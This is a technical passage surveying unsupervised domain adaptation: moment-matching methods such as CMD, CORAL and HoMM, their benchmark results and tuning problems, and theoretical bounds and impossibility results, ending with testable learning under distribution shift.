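| Method | Average target accuracy, per cent |
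|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 76.3 |
| CORAL | 76.7 |
| Transfer component analysis | 77.2 |
| MMD | 78.1 |
| CMD | 79.8 |

Domain-adversarial training replaces the moment penalty with a second classifier trained to distinguish source features from target features, while the feature map is trained to make that classifier fail. Transfer component analysis is an older method based on the maximum mean discrepancy. The central moment discrepancy ranked first in eleven of the twelve tasks. In the transfer from books to kitchen appliances, it raised accuracy from 74.5 to 81.3 per cent.

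The comparison looks fair to MMD, and if anything generous. Zellinger and colleagues chose MMD's $\lambda$ and $\beta$ by reverse validation. They trained a second network on the target reviews, using the first network's predicted labels, and scored each choice of parameters by the second network's accuracy on the source, where the labels are known. Without this search, MMD was not competitive.

CORAL may have been at a disadvantage. It ran at its default weight of 1, and its penalty is usually far smaller than the CMD because it squares the differences and divides by the number of matrix entries. Chen, Fu and colleagues used weights from 300 to $10^7$ for a penalty of the same form.

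The gains were larger but less consistent on digit images. The table gives accuracies for three pairs of data sets: from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, from handwritten digits to the same digits on coloured backgrounds, and from computer-generated digits to house numbers.

| Method | House numbers to handwritten | Handwritten to coloured | Generated to house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
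| No adaptation | 66.7 | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| CMD | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| CMD with covariances | 86.3 | 88.0 | 85.4 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 76.7 | 73.9 | 91.1 |

Adding the covariances between features helped in two tasks and made no real difference in the third.

On the Amazon reviews, Zellinger found that moment orders $m=3$, 4, 6 and 7 all gave accuracies within half a per cent of the accuracy for $m=5$. Orders 1 and 2 did worse in many tasks.

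HoMM behaves differently because it matches one order at a time. Chen, Fu and colleagues report accuracies of 71.9, 89.5, 96.5, 95.7, 94.8 and 91.5 per cent for orders 1 to 6 when transferring from house numbers to handwritten digits. At order 10, accuracy was 58.6 per cent, below the 67.3 per cent without adaptation. They suspect that their batches, with only 128 inputs from each domain, were too small to estimate high-order moments.

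### What happens when others run the methods

The Office images are best for comparing results across research groups. They show 31 kinds of office object in Amazon product pictures, webcam images and digital SLR photographs. In 2017, Zellinger and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 79.9 per cent for the CMD and called it a new state of the art. But they took their features from a stronger pretrained network than most competitors used, and that network reached 75.5 per cent without any adaptation. When Zellinger repeated the test in the thesis with AlexNet, an older network that many competitors used, the CMD averaged 71.7 per cent, compared with 72.1 for CORAL and 74.3 for domain-adversarial training.

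*Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* (Gharib, Hartmann and Klami, 2025) reran the main moment-matching methods with one shared network. The table compares averages over the same five tasks. It omits the task of adapting from webcam to SLR images, which networks solve almost perfectly without adaptation.

| Method | Zellinger, AlexNet | Chen, Fu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Gharib and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
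|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.7 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| CORAL | 66.6 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| CMD | 66.2 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| HoMM, up to or at order 3 | – | 80.6 | 76.8 |

All the methods improve on the unadapted network in all three columns, but their ranking is much less stable. HoMM beats the CMD by 7.5 points in experiments by HoMM's inventors and by 1.5 in the rerun. CORAL is slightly ahead of the CMD in two columns and behind it in the third.

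One likely reason is how $\lambda$ was chosen. Without target labels, it cannot be tuned for target accuracy. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe a grid search in which the best values differed between tasks, and they do not mention a way to choose them without target labels. Gharib and colleagues tuned their weight on one Office task and kept it for the others, which is stricter but still uses target labels for that one task.

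In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compare methods after choosing each one's settings without target labels. The benchmark covers 20 methods without deep networks, including CORAL and several based on the MMD, and three deep methods, on images, text, tables and biomedical signals. To choose settings, they use scores such as the confidence of the predictions on the target or a form of reverse validation. They also choose settings with target labels for comparison, and report a clear gap between the two ways of choosing. They think many papers overstate their methods' accuracy because they do not validate properly. They also point to earlier benchmarks on images and time series in which deep methods did much worse when settings were chosen realistically.

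*ADATIME* (2022), a benchmark for time series, reported more positive results. It found that adaptation methods from computer vision also work well on time series, and that settings can be chosen reliably enough using the error on source data, or a version of that error that gives more weight to inputs resembling the target data.

This criticism applies less to the CMD's results on reviews than to most others, since Zellinger used one fixed setting for all twelve tasks. A gain of four or five points there is credible. The much larger gains in some papers are probably due in part to tuning.

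### Distances that ignore scale

Training can reduce the CMD without reducing the L1 distance between the source and target features. Replacing every feature $z$ by $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{10}(z-\tfrac12)$ and multiplying the classifier's weights by 10, with a matching change to its constant term, leaves the outputs the same. The L1 distance also stays the same, because the map is one-to-one, but the CMD falls to a tenth of its value or less. CORAL and HoMM have the same weakness, although a penalty on large weights limits it in practice. Zellinger's theorem excludes such features through its smoothness condition, but the training objective does not enforce that condition.

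Gharib and colleagues use a distance without this loophole. They combine the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features into one matrix,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma+\mu\mu^{T}&\mu\\ \mu^{T}&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and do so for the source and for the target. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{s+1}$ be the eigenvalues of $P_S^{-1}P_T$, which all equal 1 if the two matrices agree. The affine-invariant distance is

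$$d_A=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\log^2\lambda_i}.$$

The Hilbert distance, $\log(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min})$, is an alternative that takes less compute, where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $P_S^{-1}P_T$. Rescaling, rotating or shifting the features changes $P_S$ and $P_T$ to $AP_SA^T$ and $AP_TA^T$ for the same matrix $A$. This leaves the eigenvalues of $P_S^{-1}P_T$ unchanged, so the network can't reduce the distance by shrinking its features.

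The two normal densities with means 0.50 and 0.51 show the benefit. Their CMD is 0.01 whatever their common standard deviation. By contrast, $d_A$ is $2\sinh^{-1}(t/2)$ when the means are $t$ standard deviations apart.

| Standard deviation | CMD | $d_A$ | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 2.00 |

$d_A$ therefore follows the L1 distance quite well for normal densities, but it may not do so for other densities because it uses only two orders of moments.

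This also limits the bound that Gharib and colleagues derive. It says that the target risk exceeds the source risk by at most

$$2\tanh\!\big(d_H(p,q)/4\big)+\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ measures the difference between the labelling functions and is zero under covariate shift. But $d_H(p,q)$ here is a distance between the densities themselves, the logarithm of the largest value of $p/q$ times the largest value of $q/p$. Training minimises a distance between the moment matrices, which is a different quantity.

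The densities $1+cs$ and $1-cs$ have the same mean and variance, so the distance between their matrices is zero, but the distance between the densities is $2\log\frac{1+c}{1-c}$. The first term of the bound is $2c$, which is exactly their L1 distance. For two normal densities with different means, the ratio $p/q$ is unbounded, so this term is 2 and the bound is vacuous. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for a network trained until the matrices agree.

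The method works well in experiments. With $d_A$, Gharib and colleagues reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on the five Office tasks, 2.1 points more than the best older method. They also tested it on VisDA, where the network trains on computer-drawn objects and must recognise objects in video frames. They tuned the settings on a separate set of photographs, so they did not use the video frames for tuning. Accuracy rose from 34.5 per cent without adaptation to 74.8 per cent with $d_A$. The CMD with three orders reached 73.3 per cent, but its results varied by 4.6 points between runs, so ten runs are too few to show which is better.

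Matrix inversion restricts the method to few features and large batches. Gharib and colleagues used 42 features and batches of 700 on Office, and started the alignment only once the matrix was safely invertible. When they varied the number of features on one Office task, every method they compared did best with 32 to 128, far fewer than the pretrained network provides. This may be partly because moments are easier to estimate when there are fewer features.

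### Matching the derivatives of the loss

*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) studies domain generalisation, where the network trains on several labelled sources and no target data, not even unlabelled inputs. Its theory connects feature moments to the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights $\theta$.

Suppose one choice of weights, $\theta^*$, minimises the loss on every source. The gradients vanish there, so near $\theta^*$ the loss on source $i$ exceeds its minimum by about

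$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^TH_i(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $H_i$ is that source's Hessian. Suppose also that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\nu>0$ in every direction. If $\theta$ comes within $\eta$ of the minimum on every source, then $\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ is at most $2\eta/\nu$. For two sources $i$ and $j$, the excess losses therefore differ by at most about

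$$\frac{\eta}{\nu}\,\|H_i-H_j\|_F ,$$

where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. If the Hessians agree, a nearly optimal classifier for one source is nearly optimal for the others to the same degree. Without a common minimum, the bound has further terms for the gradients and for how far $\theta^*$ is from each source's own optimum.

For two classes and the logistic loss, the Hessian is the average of $\pi(1-\pi)\,zz^T$, where $z$ is the feature vector and $\pi$ the predicted probability of class 1. It is therefore a matrix of second moments that gives the most weight to inputs with uncertain predictions. An input with $\pi=0.5$ has about 25 times the weight of one with $\pi=0.99$. CORAL weights all inputs equally, so it matches Hessians only approximately. Giving uncertain inputs more weight makes sense for a classifier because its errors under a small shift tend to occur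 near its decision boundary.

Chen, Si and colleagues extend their theory to the target by assuming that it is a mixture of the sources. Most of their result for the target comes from this assumption, because the loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the losses on its components and so cannot exceed the loss on the worst source, whatever the moments or Hessians are. They argue that mixtures of many normal densities can approximate any smooth density, but mixtures of a few given sources form a much smaller family. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail or be impossible to check. The theory helps to explain how a classifier can do equally well on all its sources, but it is of little use for a target unlike any of them.

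Their algorithm computes each source's gradients and Hessians from explicit formulas and penalises differences in these between sources. Its accuracy on five image data sets averaged 71.5 per cent, compared with 69.2 for ordinary training, 68.7 for CORAL and 71.2 for Fishr, an earlier method that matches the variances of gradients. These figures use settings chosen with held-out data from the test domain. Most of the gain over ordinary training comes from one artificial data set, in which a digit's colour is a misleading clue. On the other four, the new method is about one point better than ordinary training, and CORAL about one point worse.

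### Whether the theory explains the gains

The trained networks are far from meeting the conditions of Zellinger's theorem. For five features, the worked case requires billions of examples and a CMD below about $10^{-11}$. The review experiments had 50 features and 2,000 reviews per department. If each feature has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference in means between two samples of that size from the same distribution would typically be enough to give a CMD of about 0.04.

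In a small experiment in the thesis, Zellinger measured how much the source and target features still differed after training. The source consists of three classes of points in the plane, and the target is a shifted and rotated version of them. The network classified 86.7 per cent of the target points correctly without the CMD and 99.7 per cent with it. Zellinger then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the source and target distributions of each of the 15 hidden features. Before adaptation 13 features differed significantly, and afterwards five still did. With 639 points on each side, a difference is significant at the chosen level only if the two cumulative distribution functions are about 0.09 apart somewhere. The L1 distance between source and target features was therefore probably still 0.18 or more, which would allow an error of at least nine per cent, although the actual error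 was 0.3 per cent.

The theory correctly suggests that covariances should help when features depend on each other, and that the scale of the features matters. It predicts the effect of adding moment orders less well, since each additional order multiplies the constant $C$ in the theorem by about 4.5, while the accuracy stays flat from order 3 to order 7.

A simpler mechanism may explain much of the gain. The last layer of these networks computes scores of the form $w\cdot z+b$ and compares them. If the feature means agree, each score has the same mean on source and target, and if the covariances also agree, it has the same variance. A shift then cannot push most target inputs across the decision boundary in one direction, which is a common way for a classifier to fail on new data. This requires only rough agreement in the first two moments, and matching those moments produces most of the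 improvement in the experiments.

Making the averages equal helps only if they should be equal. If 80 per cent of the book reviews are favourable but only 50 per cent of the kitchen reviews are, a good classifier should give the two departments different average scores, which the penalty discourages.

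## When features match but labels do not

Suppose training gives the features of book reviews and kitchen reviews the same distribution. The risk bound then reduces to the source risk plus the joint error $\lambda^*$. But $\lambda^*$ includes the target risk of a classifier, which depends on kitchen labels that nobody has. Reversing every kitchen label would leave the unlabelled reviews unchanged, yet it would raise a classifier's target risk from 0.02 to 0.98. The available data therefore give only a lower limit on $\lambda^*$, which is the smallest source risk in the class. Assuming covariate shift would rule out this reversal for inputs that also occur in the source, but the assumption would have to hold for the features, because the classifier receives nothing else.

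### How a feature map changes the labelling rule

Let $l$ be the labelling function that both departments share, and $g$ the feature map. Among target inputs with feature value $z$, the probability that the correct label is 1 is

$$l_q^g(z)=\frac{\int_{g(x)=z} l(x)\,q(x)\,dx}{\int_{g(x)=z} q(x)\,dx}.$$

The target version $l_q^g(z)$ is the average of $l$ over all texts that $g$ sends to $z$, weighted by how common each text is in the target. The source version $l_p^g(z)$ uses weights from $p$ instead of $q$, so the two can differ even though $l$ is the same. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give this formula in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* and point out that the two averages agree for general $p$ and $q$ only if $g$ is invertible.

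For example, "thin" is a complaint in a book review that mentions a "thin plot" but praise in a slicer review that mentions "thin slices". The full text shows which is meant, so covariate shift can hold for the texts. A penalty on features that reveal the department pushes the network to ignore "plot" and "slices", leaving only "thin", which counts against a book and in favour of a slicer. Gharib and colleagues assume covariate shift for the inputs, but when their bound is applied to features, its term for the difference between labelling functions need not be zero.

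If the features match perfectly, $\lambda^*$ is at least the average absolute difference between $l_p^g$ and $l_q^g$, because any classifier's error probabilities on source and target at a given $z$ add up to at least $|l_p^g(z)-l_q^g(z)|$.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which alignment raises $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1. The source is uniform on $(-1,0)$ with label 1 above $-1/2$, and the target is uniform on $(1,2)$ with label 1 below $3/2$. A classifier that outputs 1 only between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ is always right. A feature map that moves source inputs one unit to the right and target inputs one unit to the left makes both distributions uniform on $(0,1)$, but the label is then 1 above $1/2$ for the source and below $1/2$ for the target. At each point, every classifier is wrong for exactly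 one of the two domains, so its source and target risks sum to 1. A classifier with no source error therefore has a target risk of 1 after alignment, compared with $1/2$ for a classifier that outputs 1 above $-1/2$ on the original inputs.

A different feature map, $|x-\tfrac12|$, would have worked. It makes both distributions uniform on $(1/2,3/2)$, and in both the label is 1 exactly when the feature is below 1. Both maps give zero source risk and zero distance between the features, so the training objective does not favor the one that works.

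The good and bad maps can even be equally simple. Johansson and colleagues take inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ in a square centred at the origin, with label 1 when $x_2>0$. The source fills the upper left and lower right quadrants, and the target fills the other two. A network that keeps only $x_2$ can classify every input correctly. A network that keeps only $x_1$ can classify every source input correctly by outputting 1 when $x_1<0$, but it then gets every target input wrong. Each coordinate alone is uniform in both distributions, so the CMD of the raw inputs is zero before training starts. CORAL would detect the difference in their covariances, but once the network drops either coordinate, no statistic of the features can distinguish source from target.

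### Different shares of positive labels

Suppose half of the book reviews and 90 per cent of the kitchen reviews are favourable, and the feature distributions match perfectly. A classifier then marks the same share $a$ of reviews as favourable in both departments. Its risk is at least $|a-0.5|$ on books, the source, and at least $|a-0.9|$ on kitchen, the target, because the share it marks as favourable can differ from the true share only through errors. The two risks therefore sum to at least 0.4 for any $a$, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on books is wrong on at least 40 per cent of the kitchen reviews.

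If the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is $t$, the shares that the classifier marks as favourable can differ by up to $t$, and the limit falls to $0.4-t$. Matching finitely many moments does not guarantee that $t$ is small. But if the classifier applies a threshold to a single score, we can replace $t$ with the Kolmogorov distance between the score's two distributions, which is often much smaller. The limit may therefore stay above zero even when the distributions agree only roughly.

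Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same kind with a different distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of two distributions from their equal mixture, and in bits it lies between 0 and 1. Let $d_Y$ be its square root for the true labels in source and target, and $d_Z$ its square root for the features. If $d_Y\ge d_Z$, then

$$E_p|f-l_p^g|+E_q|f-l_q^g|\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2 .$$

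The proof goes from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, and finally to the true target labels. The first and last steps are at most the square roots of the source and target risks, respectively. The middle step is at most $d_Z$, because predicting labels from features cannot increase the distance.

In the review example this bound is only 0.07, compared with 0.4 from counting. It can be better than counting when the features match only partly. Suppose no source inputs and 10 per cent of target inputs are positive, and the features have densities $1+0.1s$ and $1-0.1s$. Counting gives a limit of zero, while the bound is 0.01. Neither helps in the two-interval example, where half of the inputs are positive in both the source and the target, yet the risks sum to 1.

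Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on pairs of digit data sets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The data sets also differ in other ways that could have caused the decline. However, the decline also appeared in tests on artificially unbalanced data.

### Missing overlap and lost information

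A classifier also doesn't need the whole distributions to match. If the source is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target density is $2x$, their L1 distance is 1/2, but under covariate shift this does no harm, because weighting each source example by $2x$ makes the average source error an unbiased estimate of the target risk. Problems arise only where target inputs occur but source inputs are rare or absent.

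Johansson and colleagues base a bound on this. Let $p$ and $q$ now be the densities of the features, and choose a threshold $\tau>0$ below which the source counts as too thin. Then

$$E_q|f-l_q^g|\;\le\;E_p\big[w\,|f-l_p^g|\big]+\int_{p<\tau,\;q>p}(q-p)\,dz+\eta,$$

where the weight $w$ is $q/p$ if $p\ge\tau$ and 1 otherwise. The integral measures missing overlap. The last term,

$$\eta=E_q\big[|f-l_q^g|-|f-l_p^g|\big],$$

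is the extra target error that comes from information the feature map has discarded. It is zero for an invertible map, and it is 1 in the square example when the network keeps only $x_1$. The first two terms can be estimated from the available data, although density ratios are hard to estimate with many features. Estimating $\eta$ takes target labels.

An invertible map, however, cannot create overlap where the inputs have none. The network has to merge different inputs to bring source and target together, and this merging can make $\eta$ large. Without overlap, unlabelled data cannot determine whether a classifier's target risk is low. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, gives the standard argument, which uses two labelling rules that agree wherever source inputs occur and give opposite labels elsewhere. If a share $a$ of target inputs lies where no source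 inputs occur, any classifier's target risks under the two rules sum to at least $a$, so at least one of them is at least $a/2$.

Experiments by Johansson and colleagues fit this view. They used handwritten digits as the source and removed one digit after another from the target. The source covered every remaining digit well, so plain training on the source did well, but domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the target was digits on coloured backgrounds, domain-adversarial training helped when few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than plain training as more were removed. Keeping the adapted features and refitting only the classifier with target labels brought accuracy close to that of a network trained fully on the target. The features had therefore kept most of the information about the digits, and the error came mainly from applying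 the source's labelling rule to them.

### Which assumptions are enough

The usual assumptions are covariate shift, a small $\lambda^*$, and a small distance between the input distributions, measured only on the sets where two classifiers of the class disagree. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid these failures under covariate shift with only one of the other two assumptions. A small distance and a small $\lambda^*$ together are enough to avoid them.

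Covariate shift and a small distance between source and target do not guarantee a low target risk. For a small number $\xi$, let the source be uniform on the odd multiples of $\xi$ in $[0,1]$, all with label 0, and the target uniform on the even multiples, with labels either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because source and target have no point in common. The distance is small because classifiers with a single cut-off disagree on intervals, and every interval has nearly the same probability under both distributions. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and the target risks of any classifier it outputs sum to 1 across the two cases. Therefore, for any algorithm, one of the two labellings leads to a target risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

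The moments are close here too. If there are the same number of points of each kind, the target is the source shifted by $\xi$, so the $n$-th moments differ by at most $n\xi$. But the L1 distance is 2, so the result doesn't contradict the bound without $\lambda^*$ that holds under covariate shift.

Even under covariate shift, a small $\lambda^*$ does not guarantee low target error when the distributions are far apart. In the proof, all target inputs lie in a short stretch of $[0,1]$ that contains few source inputs. For either labeling of the target, some threshold fits the target labels with little error on the source, so $\lambda^*$ is small in both cases and the learner cannot tell from the data which threshold to use. In a variant without covariate shift, reweighting the source to favor inputs in that stretch can lower the target risk from 1 to 0 or raise it from 0 to 1, depending on the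 unseen target labels.

Overlap helps, but it may take enormous samples to exploit it. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume covariate shift and a small known class that contains a perfect classifier for the target. Ben-David's slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) state the result for a finite set of $M$ possible inputs, each at least half as likely in the source as in the target. There is a class of VC dimension 1 for which no algorithm can guarantee a target risk of at most $r$ with probability $1-\delta$ unless source and target samples together contain at least

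$$\sqrt{(1-2(r+\delta))\,M}$$

inputs. If an input records only which of 100 words occur in a text, $M$ is $2^{100}$. With $r=\delta=0.1$, the minimum is about 870 trillion inputs, although most of them can be unlabelled.

If the known class contains a perfect classifier for the source, learning the source is enough, since the target risk is then at most twice the source risk. Giving each target input the label of its nearest source neighbour also works if we assume that the boundaries between classes run through sparsely populated regions. However, halving the part of the bound that depends on sample size then requires $2^{N+1}$ times as many source labels for $N$ features, or 2,048 times as many for ten.

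All these theorems concern the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead averages over a probability distribution of possible problems, each consisting of a source, a target and a labelling rule. The best algorithm gives each target input its most probable label given all the data. In one example, the source lies on a vertical line segment and the target on a parallel segment at an unknown height. The upper half of each segment has one label and the lower half the other. One labelled source point shows which half has which label, and unlabelled target points show where the middle of the target segment is. Matching the mean heights would solve this problem completely, even though the two distributions do not overlap and the usual distances suggest that adaptation is hopeless.

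The example shows that moment matching relies in practice on the labelling rule moving along with the inputs. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify the probabilities their method requires.

### Guessed labels, reweighting and real labels

Several methods match features separately within each class. If favourable reviews have the same feature distribution for books as for kitchen appliances, and so do unfavourable ones, a difference in the share of favourable reviews doesn't change the classifier's error rate on either class. A classifier that is wrong on 5 per cent of favourable and 15 per cent of unfavourable reviews then has a risk of 10 per cent on books, where half the reviews are favourable, and 6 per cent on kitchen appliances, where 90 per cent are. But matching within classes requires target labels, and these methods use the classifier's own guesses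 in their place.

*CPDA* (2026), a method for time series, bounds the error that wrong guesses cause in the class-by-class distance. This error is at most proportional to the average L1 distance between guessed and true label probabilities. When each guess and each true label puts all its probability on one class, that average is twice the target risk, so the bound is useful only if the target risk is already small. In the square example, a network that keeps only $x_1$ guesses every target label wrong, yet its features match perfectly within each guessed class. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) acknowledges that its analysis of such matching does not by itself guarantee a lower target error.

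Guessed labels are safer when covariate shift holds for the inputs themselves and the source covers the target. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) proves a risk bound for this setting, under further regularity conditions. The guesses add only a small term to the bound, which becomes negligible with a moderate number of unlabelled target inputs. The main drawback is that a severe shift reduces the effective number of source labels, for example from 10,000 to about 100.

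Under label shift, the shares of the classes change but the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so one can compute the new shares without target labels. Suppose a classifier marks as favourable 80 per cent of favourable book reviews, 20 per cent of unfavourable book reviews, and 74 per cent of all kitchen reviews. The true share $\pi$ of favourable kitchen reviews satisfies $0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.74$, so it is 0.9. If half of the book reviews are favourable, one retrains with weight 1.8 on the favourable book reviews and 0.2 on the unfavourable ones. Solving for $\pi$ involves dividing by the difference between 0.8 and 0.2. If the classifier's rates were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, a sampling error in the share of kitchen reviews marked favourable would be multiplied by ten in the estimate of $\pi$.

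Aligning the features first would ruin this estimate, because the classifier would mark half of the reviews as favourable in both departments and the calculation would return a share of 0.5. The assumption is also doubtful for reviews, since praise for a fryer uses different words from praise for a novel. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) accounts for such differences with a separate term in its error bound, but measuring that term also requires target labels.

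Labelling some target data gives a bound that requires no assumption about moments, entropy or $\lambda^*$. If the shop labels 600 randomly chosen kitchen reviews and keeps them out of training, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that a given classifier's target risk is at most five percentage points above its error rate on those reviews. In the square example, a single label would reveal which coordinate to keep. Target labels can also be used in training. In "A theory of learning from different domains", Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight target errors against source errors, given the two sample sizes, the distance between the distributions and the complexity of the class.

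## Guarantees for simple classifiers

The entropy and smoothness conditions restrict the target density, which we cannot choose, and they are hard to verify from unlabelled inputs. An alternative is to restrict the classifiers instead. The alternating densities, for example, cause the largest errors only when the labels jump at every breakpoint. For a class of simpler rules, most of the difference between two such densities does not affect the risk, so a bound needs to count only the part that does.

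### Discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced the discrepancy distance in 2009. It is the largest amount by which the disagreement rate of two classifiers in the class changes between source and target:

$$\mathrm{disc}(p,q)=\sup_{f,h\in\mathcal F}\Big|E_q|f-h|-E_p|f-h|\Big|.$$

For labels 0 and 1 this is, up to a factor of 2, the divergence over disagreement sets that Ben-David and colleagues use. The L1 distance entered their proof only as a limit on such a change, so

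$$E_q|f-l_q|\le E_p|f-l_p|+\mathrm{disc}(p,q)+\lambda^*.$$

On a line, two classifiers with a single cut-off each disagree on an interval. For such classifiers, the discrepancy distance between the source and target distributions is therefore the largest difference between an interval's source and target probabilities. It is 0.14 for the alternating densities that share 20 moments, although their total variation distance is 1. It is easy to compute from samples by sorting all the inputs and finding, in one pass, the interval with the greatest surplus of source or target inputs.

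With many features, moderate samples would be enough to estimate this distance, but the computation becomes the obstacle. A halfspace is a linear classifier that labels inputs by which side of a hyperplane they fall on. With ten features, halfspaces can split 4,000 inputs in about $6\cdot10^{29}$ ways, and the definition compares pairs of them. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) notes that all known algorithms for this distance take exponential time even for halfspaces and decision trees. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing it is hard in general.

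### Sandwiching polynomials

Low-order moments are much cheaper to compute, and sandwiching polynomials connect them to classifiers. For a classifier $f$ and a source density $p$, these are two polynomials $r^-$ and $r^+$ of degree at most $n$ with

$$r^-(x)\le f(x)\le r^+(x)\ \text{ for all }x,\qquad E_p[r^+-r^-]\le\alpha.$$

Suppose the target has the same moments as the source up to order $n$. Then both distributions give $r^+$ the same average, and

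$$E_qf\le E_qr^+=E_pr^+\le E_pf+\alpha.$$

The same argument with $r^-$ gives $E_qf\ge E_pf-\alpha$. So the share of inputs that $f$ labels 1 changes by at most $\alpha$, whatever the target density. If each moment may differ by up to $\Delta$, the bound grows by $\Delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of a polynomial's coefficients.

Take a source that is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the classifier that outputs 1 from $1/2$ upwards. With $y=(2x-1)/\sqrt{0.6}$, two polynomials of degree 4 enclose it:

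$$r^{\pm}(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac34y-\tfrac14y^3\pm\tfrac12(1-y^2)^2.$$

The upper polynomial $r^+$ factors into $(1+y)^2(1-\tfrac54y+\tfrac12y^2)$, which is never negative, and $r^+-1$ factors into $y(1-y)^2(\tfrac34+\tfrac12y)$, which is not negative for $y\ge0$. The check for the lower polynomial follows by symmetry. Under the uniform density, the upper polynomial averages 0.722 and the lower one 0.278. Any target with the same first four moments therefore has between 27.8 and 72.2 per cent of its inputs at or above the cut-off, compared with 50 per cent for the source.

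These limits cannot be improved. A distribution with 4/9 of its mass at 1/2 and 5/18 at each of 0.113 and 0.887 has the same four moments, and a tiny shift can put the middle mass on either side of the cut-off.

The gap narrows slowly as the degree rises. For the uniform source, a gap of 0.05 requires a degree of about 60. For a standard normal source with the cut-off at its mean, the smallest possible gap is about $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, so the same gap requires a degree of more than 1,200. Adding features increases the number of mixed moments to compare but does not raise this degree. If $x$ is a vector of independent standard normal features and $v$ has length 1, then $v\cdot x$ is also standard normal, so the same polynomials, applied to $v\cdot x$, enclose the halfspace.

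### Learning with the option to reject

The risk depends on where the trained classifier and the correct rule disagree, so preserving the share of positive labels is not enough to bound it. The correct rule is also unknown, so nobody can compute its sandwiching polynomials. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan avoid both problems in a model they call testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning).

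A TDS learner receives labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the target risk of its classifier is at most $\alpha$ when some classifier in the class makes no errors on source or target. Otherwise the limit is a constant times $\lambda^*$, plus $\alpha$.
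- **Completeness.** If source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The target distribution can be anything, but the source inputs must follow a known distribution, such as the standard normal distribution with independent features. Directly testing whether the source and target distributions are the same would not work, because even in simple cases such tests need a number of samples exponential in the number of features.

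It is convenient here to use the labels $-1$ and $1$. Let $n$ be the degree of the sandwiching polynomials for the class. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues has three steps:

1. Compute all moments of the target sample up to order $2n$, and reject if any differs from the source's moment by more than a tolerance $\Delta$.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial $\hat r$ of degree at most $n$ to the source labels by least squares, with a limit $B$ on the size of its coefficients.
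3. Accept, and output the sign of $\hat r$.

The proof relies on a transfer lemma about two polynomials $r_1$ and $r_2$ of degree at most $n$. The square of their difference has degree at most $2n$, so its average depends only on moments up to order $2n$. If the source and target agree on those moments, the average squared difference is the same on both. If there are $N$ features and the moments agree only to within $\Delta$, the two averages differ by at most about $B^2N^{4n}\Delta$.

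Now let $f$ be the correct rule, and write $\|g\|_p$ for $\sqrt{E_p g^2}$. To keep the constants simple, assume that the moments agree exactly, that labelled data are unlimited and that $f$ belongs to the class. Let $\gamma=\|r^+-r^-\|_p^2$ be the average squared gap. Because $f$ lies between $r^-$ and $r^+$ everywhere,

$$\|f-\hat r\|_q\le\|f-r^-\|_q+\|r^--\hat r\|_q\le\|r^+-r^-\|_q+\|r^--\hat r\|_q.$$

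Both terms on the right contain only polynomials, so the lemma allows replacing $q$ by $p$. The first term becomes $\sqrt\gamma$. For the second, least squares fits the source labels at least as well as $r^-$ does, so $\|f-\hat r\|_p\le\sqrt\gamma$, and hence $\|r^--\hat r\|_p\le2\sqrt\gamma$. Adding the two terms gives $\|f-\hat r\|_q\le3\sqrt\gamma$. Wherever the sign of $\hat r$ is wrong, $\hat r$ differs from $f$ by at least 1, so the target risk is at most $9\gamma$. Klivans and colleagues also allow for sampling errors and for labels that no classifier in the class fits perfectly. They require $\gamma\le\alpha/100$ and obtain a target risk of at most $32\lambda^*+\alpha$.

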